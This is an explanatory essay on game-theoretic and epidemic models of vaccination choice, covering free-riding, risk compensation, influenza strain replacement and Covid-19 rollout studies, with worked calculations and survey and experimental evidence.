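When δ is below about 0.3, nobody uses self-protection. As δ rises from about 0.3 to 0.4, self-protection replaces vaccination and the epidemic grows. People save money and trouble by giving up the vaccine, but not enough to make up for the additional infections, so their total payoff falls. Above 0.4, nobody vaccinates, and further improvements in self-protection shrink the epidemic.

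The reason is easiest to see in a mixed population of people who know their risk and compare expected costs. Vaccination costs c for certain. Self-protection costs b, plus a (1 − δ)w chance of infection, where w is the risk to an unprotected person. If some people choose each, the two must cost the same, so

w = (c − b)/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side rises with δ. If masks get better, people will rely on them at a higher level of risk, so they keep abandoning the vaccine until the risk reaches that level.

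The table compares people who calculate in this way with people who copy others. It uses Zhang and colleagues' imitation equations and the final-size relation for R0 = 2. Costs are averages per person, with the cost of one infection set to 1.

| Success of self-protection (δ) | Epidemic size, calculating | Cost, calculating | Epidemic size, copying | Cost, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 0.40 | 34% | 0.46 |
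| 0.3 | 28% | 0.40 | 40% | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 27% | 0.37 | 47% | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 19% | 0.29 | 41% | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 9% | 0.17 | 28% | 0.33 |

Among people who calculate, the epidemic is slightly larger at δ = 0.3, but they are no worse off. As long as some of them still vaccinate, everyone's expected cost is c, so the lower cost of protection exactly offsets the additional infections.

At δ = 0.3, people who copy others lose nearly 0.5 on average from self-protection but only 0.4 from vaccination. However, about six in ten of those who protect themselves stay healthy and lose only 0.1, and each of them makes the vaccine look like a waste to a vaccinated neighbour. The fall in total payoff therefore depends on how people learn as well as on the new option.

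Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern on random networks, on networks with a few very well-connected people, and in a mixed population. However, the transmission rate they list for the mixed population implies R0 = 1.3, which is too low for anyone to keep vaccinating under their copying rule. Epidemics were larger on the grid than on the other networks, although disease normally spreads less easily on a grid. They explain that people on the grid who do nothing can shelter behind protected neighbours, which encourages more people to do nothing.

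### The parallel with road traffic

The paper's title refers to a discovery about roads that the German mathematician Dietrich Braess made in 1968. Futility Closet's *Braess’ Paradox* (2016) gives an example with 4,000 drivers and two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

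Then someone builds a very fast shortcut that lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. A narrow road takes only 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, so every driver takes the shortcut. Each trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85 minutes, so nobody switches back.

Self-protection resembles the shortcut, because each person has a good reason to use it but things get worse when everyone does. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) compares Braess's paradox to the prisoner's dilemma, since both have a Nash equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. Zhang and colleagues draw the same comparison for their epidemic game.

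But the parallel is loose. The drivers all lose 15 minutes even though each calculates correctly. In the mixed population above, people who calculate correctly do as well as before or better when self-protection improves.

Zhang and colleagues warn that teaching people to protect themselves could enlarge an epidemic. For this to happen, people would have to use masks instead of the vaccine, as they must in the model because they can choose only one, and the precaution would have to be mediocre. Among the copiers in the table, raising δ from 0.35 to 0.6 cuts the epidemic from 47% of the population to 28%. Even the largest epidemic is far below the 80% that R0 = 2 produces when nobody takes any precautions.

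### When precautions fall as coverage rises

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments began vaccinating people while asking everyone to keep their distance. *The importance of sustained compliance with physical distancing during COVID-19 vaccination rollout* (Teslya, Rozhnova and colleagues, 2022) modelled what would happen if people stopped distancing as more of the population got vaccinated.

The model is set to match the Netherlands in November 2020. Of 17 million people, about 112,000 were infectious and 8% had recovered, and each case was infecting 1.1 others on average. About 65% of people were complying with distancing. In the model, they have about 3 contacts a day, and those who don't comply have 8.8. Vaccinated people stop distancing and have about 13, close to the pre-pandemic average of 15.

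Unvaccinated people start distancing when cases rise, and they stop sooner when more of the population is vaccinated. They distance for 30 days on average when no one is vaccinated, but for only about a week once a third of the population is.

Teslya and colleagues compared a slow rollout, which reaches 10% of the population in six months, with a fast one that reaches almost 60%. They based the slow rate on Belarus and the fast one on Israel. In their model, the vaccine fully protects some recipients against infection and leaves the rest unprotected.

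If the vaccine protects 91% of recipients, hospitalisations fall below the no-vaccination level almost immediately, and the fast rollout prevents more of them. If it protects only 60%, both rollouts lead to more hospitalisations over the first three and six months than no vaccination would. For the original variant, the fast rollout leads to the larger increase.

Efficacy matters so much because people in the model have more contacts after they are vaccinated. Someone who was distancing goes from 3 contacts a day to 13, or 4.4 times as many. With a 60% effective vaccine, their average daily risk of infection becomes 0.4 × 4.4, or about 1.8 times what it was. The vaccine would have to be at least 77% effective to offset the extra contacts. Someone who wasn't distancing has only 1.5 times as many contacts as before, so the same vaccine cuts their risk by 40%.

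Vaccinated people whose risk of infection has risen are still much safer from severe disease. In the model, 0.2% of vaccinated people who catch the original variant go to hospital, compared with 4% of unvaccinated people who catch it, so their overall risk of going to hospital falls by about 90%. The added hospitalisations are mainly among the unvaccinated, who meet more infectious people and have also relaxed their own precautions. When the rollout is slow, vaccinated people account for only a small share of infections, and most of the excess infections come from unvaccinated people who stop distancing.

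### Why the model is not a case for vaccinating slowly

The fast rollout's larger excess is temporary. For the original variant and a 60% effective vaccine, the number of people infected at any one time falls below the level without vaccination after about six months. With the slow rollout, this can take more than 800 days. Teslya and colleagues conclude that fast vaccination prevents far more infections over periods longer than a year. They also find that a slower rollout needs a more effective vaccine to avoid an excess in the first few months.

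Keeping unvaccinated people's compliance at its earlier level reduces the excess for all the variants tested. Asking vaccinated people to limit their contacts has mixed effects. It can raise hospitalisations when the original variant is circulating and vaccination is slow, because more of unvaccinated people's contacts are then with one another rather than with immune people. Combining the two measures works better than either alone.

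The excess also depends on the government keeping restrictions the same even if cases surge, which the main runs assume. When Teslya and colleagues let the government tighten the lockdown once infections passed a set level, the excess disappeared. The Dutch government did something similar in July 2021, when it reimposed restrictions after a sharp rise in cases.

Early estimates put the efficacy of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines against infection at 80% to 95%, high enough to avoid most of the problem in the model. An Israeli estimate for the Delta variant was 64%, so the warning applies more to later variants. The model leaves out age groups and fading immunity, so Teslya and colleagues do not offer it as a forecast.

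Other models also show the danger of relaxing precautions too soon. In *The importance of non-pharmaceutical interventions during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout*, Gozzi, Bajardi and Perra (2021) simulated early relaxation in six countries, including Peru and Italy. Teslya and colleagues describe those results as consistent with their own. In *Modeling vaccination rollouts, SARS-CoV-2 variants and the requirement for non-pharmaceutical interventions*, by contrast, the government alternates between opening and closing the Italian economy on its own schedule, and vaccination reduces deaths and hospital occupancy whether it is fast or slow. Vaccination therefore seems to increase illness only if people change their precautions in response to it.

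### Did people relax after vaccination?

The model assumes that people have more contacts after they get vaccinated, and that unvaccinated people take fewer precautions as coverage rises. The best evidence supports something like the second assumption but not the first.

Buckell, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK*, used repeated interviews with a large random sample of British households. To study how people responded to their own vaccination, they followed about 161,000 adults under 65, all of whom got vaccinated at some point. Including only these people avoids comparing those who want the vaccine with those who don't, since the two groups may differ in many other ways.

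Contacts were rising throughout the period, but a first dose made little or no lasting difference to the trend. For example, the chance of having had physical contact with a child from another household in the past week rose by almost 5 percentage points per 100 days both before and after the dose. Physical contact with adults jumped briefly around the day of vaccination, probably because people counted the vaccination itself. Unvaccinated people's contacts also changed little when the last vulnerable person in their home got a first dose.

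People in the region did change their behaviour as vaccination coverage rose. Physical contacts rose most as coverage went from 5% to 25%, when the oldest and most vulnerable people were getting their first doses. The chance of physical contact with someone over 70 was almost zero until coverage reached 5%, then climbed to between 10% and 15%. Among people with jobs, the chance of working outside the home rose from 18% to 62% as coverage increased.

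Buckell and colleagues adjusted for time trends in each region, but they could not fully separate people's response to coverage from their response to official guidance, which changed partly because of vaccination. The same problem arises in the Netherlands, where restrictions eased from late April 2021 as coverage increased, according to *Dynamics of non-household contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021*. People could therefore have seen more of each other without becoming any less willing to follow the rules.

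Smaller studies mostly found that getting vaccinated made little difference to how careful a person was. Wright, Steptoe and colleagues (2021), in *Do people reduce compliance with COVID-19 guidelines following vaccination?*, matched British adults who got vaccinated at different times and found that compliance rose in all groups between October 2020 and March 2021. In Switzerland, *COVID-19 vaccination and changes in preventive behaviours* reports that mask wearing and distancing declined during the rollout, with no clear difference in trend between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, though the vaccinated were more careful throughout.

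Simple comparisons of contact numbers between vaccinated and unvaccinated people have produced conflicting results. In *The effect of COVID-19 vaccination on change in contact*, unvaccinated people reported more daily contacts than fully vaccinated people, 15.2 against 11.2 in one survey round. *Dynamics of contact behaviour by self-reported COVID-19 vaccination and infection status* found the reverse in two German studies. Such comparisons cannot show whether vaccination changed anyone's behaviour, because the groups may have differed before vaccination.

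If people mainly responded to coverage, the model's fourfold jump in contacts for newly vaccinated rule-followers is too large. The early excess from a fast rollout would then probably be smaller, because part of it comes from vaccinated people who are still susceptible and have many contacts. A slow rollout could still produce an excess, because that excess comes mostly from unvaccinated people. But British contacts increased most once vulnerable people had some protection, which is a more sensible time to relax than the model allows for. The model also treats renewed contact only as a source of infection, although seeing other people again was one reason to vaccinate.

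### When the vaccine clears the way for another strain

The result in *Intermediate levels of vaccination coverage may minimize seasonal influenza outbreaks* (Zarnitsyna, Bulusheva and colleagues, 2018) comes from the biology of influenza, which often circulates as several strains in one winter. The model includes no assumptions about people's choices.

In this model, a vaccine protects only against the strain that is dominant at the start of the season. Infection with either strain gives lasting immunity to that strain and temporary immunity to the other. If vaccination prevents most infections with the dominant strain, fewer people gain temporary immunity to the other strain, so more people are susceptible to it.

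An extreme case makes the effect clear. Suppose R0 = 2 for both strains, the vaccine is perfect against its own strain, and the other strain arrives only after the first epidemic is over. Immunity from infection covers both strains and does not fade during the season. The final-size relation then gives:

| Coverage | Infected with the vaccine strain | Infected with the other strain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
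| 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 66% | 0% | 66% |
| 21% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 30% | 36% | 26% | 62% |
| 40% | 19% | 53% | 72% |
| 50% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

The other strain cannot spread if at least half the population is immune to it. Without vaccination, the dominant strain infects 80% of people because an epidemic overshoots the herd immunity threshold. At 21% coverage, the vaccine removes the overshoot and leaves just enough immunity to keep the other strain out. Beyond that, each additional vaccination reduces immunity to the other strain, allowing it to spread. At 50% coverage, the vaccine prevents the dominant strain's epidemic, but the other strain causes one of the same size.

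This reverses the usual problem in a vaccination game. Vaccinated people raise other people's risk of infection instead of lowering it, so self-interest leads to too much vaccination. Getting vaccinated still lowers a person's own risk, by w₁(1 − w₂), where w₁ is an unvaccinated person's risk of catching the vaccine strain and w₂ is the risk of catching the other strain for anyone who has avoided the first. The factor 1 − w₂ is there because avoiding the vaccine strain gains a person nothing if they then catch the other. At a relative cost of 0.2, self-interested people keep getting vaccinated until coverage reaches about 35%, and about two-thirds of the population catches influenza, compared with half at 21% coverage.

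The full model is less extreme. Zarnitsyna and colleagues set R0 at 1.6 and vaccine efficacy at 50%, and let immunity to the other strain last between two months and a year. Over much of the range they tried, coverage between 10% and 50% gave the fewest infections. When the other strain arrived late and immunity to it lasted long, the best coverage led to 25% to 40% fewer infections than vaccinating everyone. In many other cases, coverage made only a modest difference. The effect required the vaccine strain to have a head start of about 20 days, by which time it would be about ten times as common as the other.

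The result held under several changes to the model, including separate groups for children and adults, seasonal changes in transmission, and a third strain. In every version, infection gives some immunity to other strains but the vaccine does not. The problem would disappear if the vaccine covered every circulating strain, though Zarnitsyna and colleagues note that it would return if a new strain appeared that the vaccine missed.

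### What the evidence says about the best influenza coverage

Some evidence supports the biology. Zarnitsyna and colleagues cite animal experiments in which infection gave temporary protection against other strains, and a human study in which catching one strain lowered the risk of catching another in the same season. They also point to the 2014–15 flu season in the United States. Shortly before it began, 42% of the H3N2 viruses tested resembled the vaccine strain, but over the whole season 81% of H3N2 cases came from strains the vaccine did not target.

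One strain replaced another that winter, but vaccination may not have been the cause. The newer strain could have spread because it escaped immunity from infections in earlier years, an advantage it would have had even if no one had been vaccinated.

Data from China favour higher vaccination coverage among children. *Influenza Vaccination and Non-Pharmaceutical Measure Effectiveness for Preventing Influenza Outbreaks in Schools*, a study of 462 school outbreaks in Beijing in 2018–19, associates coverage above 50% with half as many outbreaks, and suggests that high coverage helps even when the vaccine is a poor match. *Analysis of factors influencing influenza outbreaks in schools in Taicang City, China* reports average coverage of 15% in ten schools that had repeated outbreaks in early 2023 and 20% in ten that had none. *Coverage and impact of influenza vaccination among children in Minhang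 District, China* estimates that vaccinating children in this district of Shanghai averted about 13.5% of influenza cases a year, and recommends raising coverage further even where it is already high.

These findings make it unlikely that ordinary increases in school coverage do harm, but they don't test the model directly. Even a school with high coverage is in a city where most people are unvaccinated, and their infections could limit the spread of other strains to everyone. Schools that vaccinate more children may also be quicker to send sick pupils home. A direct test would compare whole regions with very different coverage over several winters and record which strains people caught.

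In other models, partial coverage is never better than full coverage. In *Antiviral use and the effects of drug resistance on the transmission dynamics*, infections keep falling as coverage rises, and about 80% coverage prevents the outbreak. That model is about drug resistance, so there is no reason for it to include a strain that evades only the vaccine.

Even if Zarnitsyna and colleagues are right, their argument may not justify lower coverage at present. In the extreme case, but with R0 = 1.6, the best outcome requires the vaccine to protect about 17% of the population. That means 34% coverage if the vaccine is 50% effective, and 51% if it is 33% effective, the average they cite for H3N2. The American adult coverage mentioned earlier, 37% to 43%, would have been too low against H3N2.

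The model also counts every infection equally, regardless of the person's age or frailty. Since vaccination lowers a person's own risk at every level of coverage in this model, limiting it would make most sense for people who are unlikely to end up in hospital.

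## Do people free-ride or wait? Experiments, surveys and coverage data

Free-riding can lower coverage only if people become less willing to get vaccinated when others do. Ibuka, Li and colleagues tested this in *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, the experiment mentioned earlier in which elderly players got vaccinated more often than young ones. In 2008, 269 students at Rutgers University played a vaccination game for money in groups of eight to ten.

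### Does other people's vaccination put players off?

Each group played 24 rounds, each representing one influenza season. Players started with 2,000 points, worth $10, and decided privately in every round whether to buy a vaccine for 20 or 60 points. An unvaccinated young player who caught influenza lost 100 points. An unvaccinated elderly player who caught it lost 150 if the disease was mild that season and 400 if it was severe. The vaccine halved both the chance of infection and the points lost. Immunity did not carry over to the next round.

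The chance of infection depended on how many people in the group got vaccinated. Players saw the full version of this table before they started:

| Share of group vaccinated | Risk if unvaccinated, low-risk rounds | Risk if unvaccinated, high-risk rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 100% |
| 10% | 70% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 100% |
| 40% | 1% | 90% |
| 60% | 0% | 70% |
| 70% | 0% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

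If w is the risk in the table, an unvaccinated young player can expect to lose 100w points. The vaccine halves both the risk and the damage, so a young player who buys it can expect to lose its price plus 25w. At a price of 20 points, it is worth buying if w is above 27%. In a low-risk round, a player who cares only about points should therefore buy it when 10% of the group is vaccinated and refuse it when 20% is. In a high-risk round, the switch from buying to refusing comes when between 60% and 70% of the group is vaccinated.

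The students reacted in the same direction, but far less sharply. As the share of other players vaccinated in the previous round rose from 0% to 100%, a player's chance of getting vaccinated fell by 19 percentage points. The chance fell from 83% to 57% in high-risk rounds and from 42% to 29% in low-risk rounds. The drop appeared among young and elderly players, with cheap and expensive vaccines, and with mild and severe influenza.

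This is good evidence that some people free-ride when the incentive is clear, but it is harder to say how strong the tendency is. In a low-risk round, nobody could catch influenza once half the group was vaccinated, yet 29% of players would still buy the vaccine after seeing everyone else buy it in the previous round. Some may have expected the others to stop buying it, which would make buying it sensible. A player who can foresee what the group will do has no reason to react to the previous round, so a weak reaction does not show that players were unselfish. The conditions also changed every three rounds, so the previous round was sometimes a poor guide to the next.

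Each past infection also raised a player's chance of getting vaccinated by about 7 percentage points, although it did not affect the risk in later rounds. People behave in roughly the same way in the game about seasonal influenza and memory. The number of infections among other players made no clear difference once Ibuka and colleagues had accounted for how many of those players were vaccinated. In I-Vax, a laboratory game described in *Digital Gamification to Enhance Vaccine Knowledge and Uptake*, players who suffered side effects were more likely to change their attitude to vaccination.

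### A game without the word "vaccine"

In *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, Lim and Zhang (2020) asked 384 students in Hong Kong whether they wanted to buy a "shield" against turning red, a wording meant to keep their opinions about vaccines out of the experiment. The shield cost 5 units and always worked. Students played 20 rounds in groups of eight, with new groups every round. The risk to people without a shield followed Bauch and Earn's formula for a disease that circulates constantly. A group needed four members with shields to have herd immunity when R0 was 2, and six when R0 was 4.

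The table gives the results. The relative cost is the cost of the shield divided by the loss from turning red, and the prediction is the Nash equilibrium in which everyone buys the shield with the same probability.

| R0 | Relative cost (c) | Predicted to buy | Bought | Groups with herd immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 52% | 55% | 79% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 68% | 60% | 33% |
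| 4 | 0.06 | 89% | 74% | 67% |

The four cases fall in the order the equilibrium predicts, but the students' choices were less extreme. In the top row, a quarter of the students bought the shield even though it cost more than it could save them on average, since a student who turned red lost 8 units and the risk was never above 50%.

In the bottom row, turning red cost 80 units and a quarter of the students went without a shield. If the others bought at the average rate, a student without a shield had about a 24% chance of turning red, an expected loss of nearly 20 units, while a shield cost 5. These students may have hoped to free-ride, but on average they would have done better to buy a shield, so a model that assumes people calculate correctly would not capture part of the reason coverage was too low.

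Groups in the bottom row bought 5.9 shields on average, almost exactly the six they needed, but a third of them still fell short. When people decide independently, some groups end up with too few shields by chance, which matters much less in a city than in a group of eight.

Lim and Zhang also ran a version of the experiment in the third row in which the risk fell in a straight line as more people bought shields. In the original version, the risk stayed high for longer and then dropped quickly near the threshold. As predicted, fewer students bought shields when the risk fell in a straight line. People therefore respond to how their risk changes with coverage, which is another reason to be careful with games that assume a straight line for convenience.

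### What happens when people learn about herd immunity

Explaining herd immunity could raise uptake, because some people will want to protect others, or lower it, because some will realise that others already protect them. Betsch, Böhm and colleagues tested this online with about 2,100 people in seven countries (*On the benefits of explaining herd immunity in vaccine advocacy*, 2017).

Participants read about two invented diseases, one with R0 = 3 and one with R0 = 15, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to get vaccinated. The vaccine had a 30% chance of causing symptoms like those of the disease, so a self-interested person should accept it only if the risk of infection is above 30%. For the less contagious disease, the risk was 43% if 42% of the population was vaccinated and 12% if 62% was, so a self-interested person should accept the vaccine in the first case and refuse it in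 the second.

The average intention fell only from 60 to 55. For the more contagious disease, it did not depend on coverage. The risk there was above 80% at both levels of coverage, so a selfish person would have accepted the vaccine either way. The result therefore can't show whether people free-ride on dangerous diseases, though some read it as a sign that they do not.

Learning about herd immunity raised the average intention to get vaccinated against the less contagious disease from 53 to 59. Nearly all of the increase came from Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, where the average rose from 45 to 57. In Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam, the average stayed at 61. An interactive simulation of an outbreak raised intention about twice as much as a written explanation.

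Free-riding did affect how well the written explanation worked. When it ended by saying that other people's vaccinations could protect the reader, it raised intentions by 6 points at low coverage but only 1 point at high coverage. When it ended by saying that the reader could protect others, it raised them by 1 point at low coverage and 7 points at high coverage. Explaining herd immunity never lowered average intentions in this study, but *Inviting free riders or appealing to prosocial behavior*, an earlier experiment with 342 people by some of the same researchers, found that stressing the benefit to the reader did.

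Lazić, Kalinova and colleagues (2021), in *Social nudges for vaccination*, repeated the main test with 543 people in the United Kingdom. An explanation that stressed protecting others raised intentions from 5.3 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale. Telling people that 20% or 80% of the country was vaccinated made no visible difference, so this experiment found no free-riding. But only about 90 people saw each figure, so the result doesn't rule out a drop of about half a point, which would be larger, relative to the length of the scale, than the drop Betsch and colleagues found. Everyone who saw a coverage figure had also just read about protecting others, which may have discouraged free-riding.

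*Emphasising herd immunity in vaccine advocacy* (2025) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 43 such experiments, with 101,720 participants in total. Emphasising herd immunity raised the motivation to vaccinate by 0.12 standard deviations on average, or about 3 or 4 points on the 100-point scale above. Simulations and virtual reality raised it by 0.29 standard deviations. The results varied a great deal between studies.

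On balance, explaining herd immunity seems to encourage more people to get vaccinated than it discourages. Most of this evidence concerns what people say they would do, and some of it involves invented diseases, without the clinic queues or vaccine rumours people face in real life. Logan, Nederhoff and colleagues (2018), in *What have you HEARD about the HERD?*, asked about real influenza vaccination and also told people about local coverage. According to a summary by MDedge, the share willing to get vaccinated rose by 7.3 percentage points among people who had not known about herd immunity. People who already distrust vaccines may need a different message. Lazić and colleagues cite a British study in which strongly hesitant people responded better to hearing about personal benefits than about benefits to others.

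### How many people waited, and how many came back

In the model of the 2009 influenza pandemic, fear of side effects leads people to wait while others get vaccinated first. Many people surveyed during the Covid-19 pandemic planned to wait. In September 2020, 39% of Canadians wanted the vaccine as soon as possible and another 38% wanted it later, according to *Until I Know It’s Safe for Me*. *Analysis of social combinations of COVID-19 vaccination* reports that 45% of people in one Japanese sample and 40% in another preferred to wait. That survey took place just after news reports of adverse reactions, which may have raised these percentages.

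Far fewer studies followed up to see what these people did. Katzman, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, surveyed American adults in April 2021 and again ten months later. They asked people who were unvaccinated and didn't plan to get vaccinated as soon as possible whether they would want the vaccine "after there is more experience with it".

| Plan in April 2021 | People followed up | Had at least one dose by February 2022 |
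|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | 103 | 96% |
| After more experience | 97 | 57% |
| No | 134 | 28% |

People who said they would wait were therefore different from people who said no, but 43% of those who said they would wait had still not had a dose by February 2022. Hundreds of millions of people had received these vaccines by then, so anyone who had wanted only to see how the first few months went could have done so. Some may have said "later" as a polite way to refuse, and others may have learned things that worried them more.

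Of those who had firmly declined, 28% changed their minds within a year, so a model that assumes refusers never change their minds would underestimate later coverage. Neither figure shows why people changed their minds. Between the two surveys, variants that spread more easily arrived and some employers began to require vaccination.

Surveys of why people did not take the H1N1 vaccine in 2009 are easier to find than counts of people who waited. *Analysis of public responses to preparedness policies*, an Israeli study, asked 1,555 people why they had not taken it. The most common answer, from 426, was that they did not feel in danger. Another 213 thought the vaccine was harmful, and 225 said it just had not worked out. Somebody who waited for safety news until the epidemic had passed could have given any of these answers.

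### What were they waiting for?

Many people said they were waiting for safety information. In *The Risk Seems Too High*, which collects people's comments on the Covid-19 vaccines, several wanted to see whether others developed side effects, including a 79-year-old and a nurse who coordinated vaccinations at a clinic. In theory, such people should get vaccinated first because they have more to lose by staying unprotected. But age can also make a new vaccine seem more dangerous, as another respondent explained when refusing to be a guinea pig. If the people most at risk from infection also fear the vaccine most, the population loses the early volunteers who would have reassured everyone else.

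A Chinese survey suggests that the risk of infection mattered too. *The Changing Acceptance of COVID-19 Vaccination in Different Epidemic Phases in China* followed 791 people through 2020. Among those willing to accept a vaccine, the share who wanted it immediately fell from 58% in March, during the severe phase of the epidemic, to 23% in November and December, when infections were few. More people wanted to wait until they could confirm that the vaccine was safe.

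This fits the earlier result that the risk of waiting is proportional to the chance of infection during the wait. With hardly any virus around, people could wait a few more months for safety data at almost no risk. However, they may also have become more cautious because the vaccine was only an idea in March and much closer to reality by the end of the year. The finding is also not evidence of free-riding on vaccination, because lockdowns and border controls had kept infections low.

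Access may explain some of the delay in the United States. Among people who planned to wait, those with household incomes below $50,000 were much less likely to have had a dose ten months later than those in the highest income group, and people who had never had an influenza vaccine were also less likely to have had one. Within the group that planned to wait, opinions about Covid-19 and vaccines did not predict who got vaccinated. Katzman and colleagues conclude that this group seems to face practical barriers, while outright refusers seem to have ideological ones.

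That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested 17 characteristics in 97 people, so about one would look important by chance. Low income can mean unpaid time off work, but it can also go with less trust in doctors. Never having had an influenza vaccine may reflect a settled dislike of vaccines as easily as a lack of time.

Few studies have tested whether people waited for others to protect them. The American question mentioned only "more experience" with the vaccine, so anyone hoping herd immunity would make vaccination unnecessary had to choose between that answer and no. A better survey would ask what would make people get vaccinated this week, such as a rise in local cases, new safety results or a clinic at their workplace. Better still, researchers could offer these things to different groups at random and count how many people in each group got vaccinated.

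### Is it free-riding if people think the vaccine is useless?

In *Vaccine Refusal Is Not Free Riding*, Bradley and Navin (2021) argue that it is a mistake to call vaccine refusal free-riding, and Bradley (2022) repeats the argument in a thesis with the same title. A free-rider knows that a public good is valuable and that contributing would be reasonable, but lets others do it. Many people who refuse vaccines believe that vaccines do not work, that they often cause serious illness, or that herd immunity does not exist, so they cannot be trying to exploit a benefit they do not believe in.

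Bradley thinks that free-riding in the full sense is rare, but gives an example. The American doctor Bob Sears advised parents who refuse the measles vaccine not to share their fears with their neighbours, because measles would return if too many people refused it.

Bradley and Navin also argue that refusal is seldom in a person's own interest, whereas free-riding should be. In their example, measles, about 95% of people must be immune to prevent outbreaks, and the vaccine works in about 95% of those who take it, so even universal vaccination only just reaches the threshold. The lifetime-risk formula from the section on childhood vaccines supports their argument. A threshold of 95% means R0 = 20. At 92% coverage, an unvaccinated person would then have a 60% lifetime risk of measles, so refusing would be in their interest only if the vaccine were more than half as bad as the disease.

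The formula assumes that measles circulates constantly, which is no longer true in many countries. Where outbreaks are rare, the risk is much lower. But Bradley and Navin point out that outbreaks often start in small clusters of unvaccinated people, and parents can seldom tell whether they live in one. Their argument is weaker for influenza because the vaccine works less well, people need it every year, and taking an afternoon off work is a real burden compared with a few days of illness.

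They also argue that nobody can both contribute to herd immunity and benefit from it, because people contribute by being immune, and immune people no longer need protection from others. On this view, refusers are not taking a benefit that they ought to help provide.

In *Can One Both Contribute to and Benefit from Herd Immunity?*, White (2021) replies that vaccinated people benefit in other ways. If fewer people have Covid-19, a vaccinated person with a broken leg is more likely to find a hospital bed. Governments can also lift restrictions for everyone, and new variants that might evade the vaccine have fewer chances to arise. Bradley and Navin defended their position in *Vaccine Refusal Is Still Not Free Riding*.

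A simpler reply applies to any vaccine that gives partial protection. People who get a leaky influenza vaccine are less likely to catch and pass on the virus, so they contribute to others' protection, but they can still catch it, so they also benefit when others are vaccinated. For the vaccinated students at Rutgers, their own risk in a low-risk round fell from 40% to zero as the rest of the group got vaccinated.

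### Could the models be right about coverage and wrong about motives?

A defender of vaccination games can accept most of what Bradley and Navin say about beliefs. People in these games need only behave as if they were weighing drawbacks and risks, and they may do this without thinking about herd immunity. Someone who hasn't seen a case of influenza for years may skip the vaccine because influenza seems rare. If it is rare because others are vaccinated, the effect on coverage is the same as if that person had planned to free-ride. Papst and colleagues take this view in *Modeling the interplay between seasonal flu outcomes and individual vaccination decisions* (2022). They define free-riding as becoming less likely to vaccinate after seeing less disease, whether or not the decision is "rational".

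They also cite a study by Parker and colleagues (2013), in which most people did not consider other people's vaccination when deciding about the influenza vaccine. Most people were therefore not free-riding deliberately, though they may have done so without planning to.

Even so, a model with the wrong motives can fit past coverage and then fail badly when something changes. Suppose 41% of a population gets vaccinated every year against an influenza virus with R0 = 2. This is what the one-season game predicts if everyone is self-interested and the vaccine is 30% as bad as influenza (c = 0.3). It is also what happens if 41% of people always accept the vaccine and the other 59% distrust it and always refuse. Coverage alone cannot tell these populations apart, but they respond differently to policy:

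| Change | Coverage if everyone is self-interested | Coverage if 59% distrust the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 41% |
| The vaccine becomes half as costly or troublesome | 46% | 41% |
| A fifth of people, chosen at random, must get vaccinated | 41% | 53% |

In the self-interested population, the requirement doesn't raise coverage because people who would have volunteered to be vaccinated no longer do, as in the earlier example with a minority of altruists. In the distrustful population, nobody drops out, so coverage rises past the herd immunity threshold.

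A test for free-riding could use any event that changes coverage in one group without changing what people outside it believe about the vaccine. Suppose one county starts vaccinating schoolchildren and a neighboring county does not. If adults free-ride, those in the first county should gradually become less likely to get vaccinated. If they refuse only because they think vaccines are dangerous, their uptake should stay the same. Surveys of motives cannot replace this test, because people may respond to a lower risk of infection without knowing that other people's vaccination lowered it.

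Whether people free-ride matters for policy. Bradley and Navin argue that small rewards can persuade free-riders but will do little for people who think vaccination is harmful. White agrees and sees this as a possible reason for mandates where nothing else works. Ntais and Talias add that a payment can backfire by making the vaccine seem unusually dangerous. They recommend checking models against data instead of taking them as literal descriptions of how people decide.

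### Time, price and belief in influenza vaccination

Fewer than half of American adults follow the advice to get an influenza vaccine every year. People who skip it mostly say they do not need it. *Drivers and barriers of seasonal influenza vaccination 2015/16 & 2019/20 to 2022/23* reports that this was the top reason in Norway in every season it covered, given by 70% of unvaccinated people in 2015/16 and 58% in 2022/23. Only 2% to 5% gave fear of side effects as their main reason. In *Influenza vaccination coverage rates among adults*, a survey in Beijing, 49% of people who had skipped three seasons in a row thought they were unlikely to catch influenza.

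These answers are only weak evidence of unplanned free-riding, although they resemble it. Most people in Beijing are unvaccinated, so other people's vaccinations can do little to protect those who feel safe there. They may instead be underestimating their risk. In Norway, "I do not need the vaccine" could also mean that the person expects influenza to be mild. If people were free-riding, more of them would feel safe in places and years with high coverage, but neither survey tests that.

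People cite lack of time and money less often. In Beijing, 16% of people under 60 said they had no spare time to get vaccinated, and 19% said the vaccine was too expensive. But these averages combine people who would like the vaccine with people who would not take it under any conditions. *Seasonal Influenza Vaccination in People who Have Contact With Birds* separates the two groups. Of 25 unvaccinated people who intended to get the vaccine, 22 said they lacked the time. Among the 98 who did not intend to, a common reason was the belief that natural immunity is better.

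Opportunity cost therefore seems to matter most to people who are already willing to be vaccinated, but there can be enough of them to affect uptake. In that small survey, 77 people had been vaccinated, and the total would have been more than a quarter higher if the other 22 had found time.

A rough calculation shows why convenience could decide whether someone gets vaccinated. Suppose an unvaccinated person has a 10% chance of catching influenza in a given winter, the vaccine is 40% effective, and an illness lasts five days. The vaccine then prevents 0.1 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.2 days of illness on average, or nearly five hours. That easily justifies twenty minutes at a pharmacy on the way home, but not half a day off work to reach a distant clinic, unless the person also worries about severe illness or infecting others.

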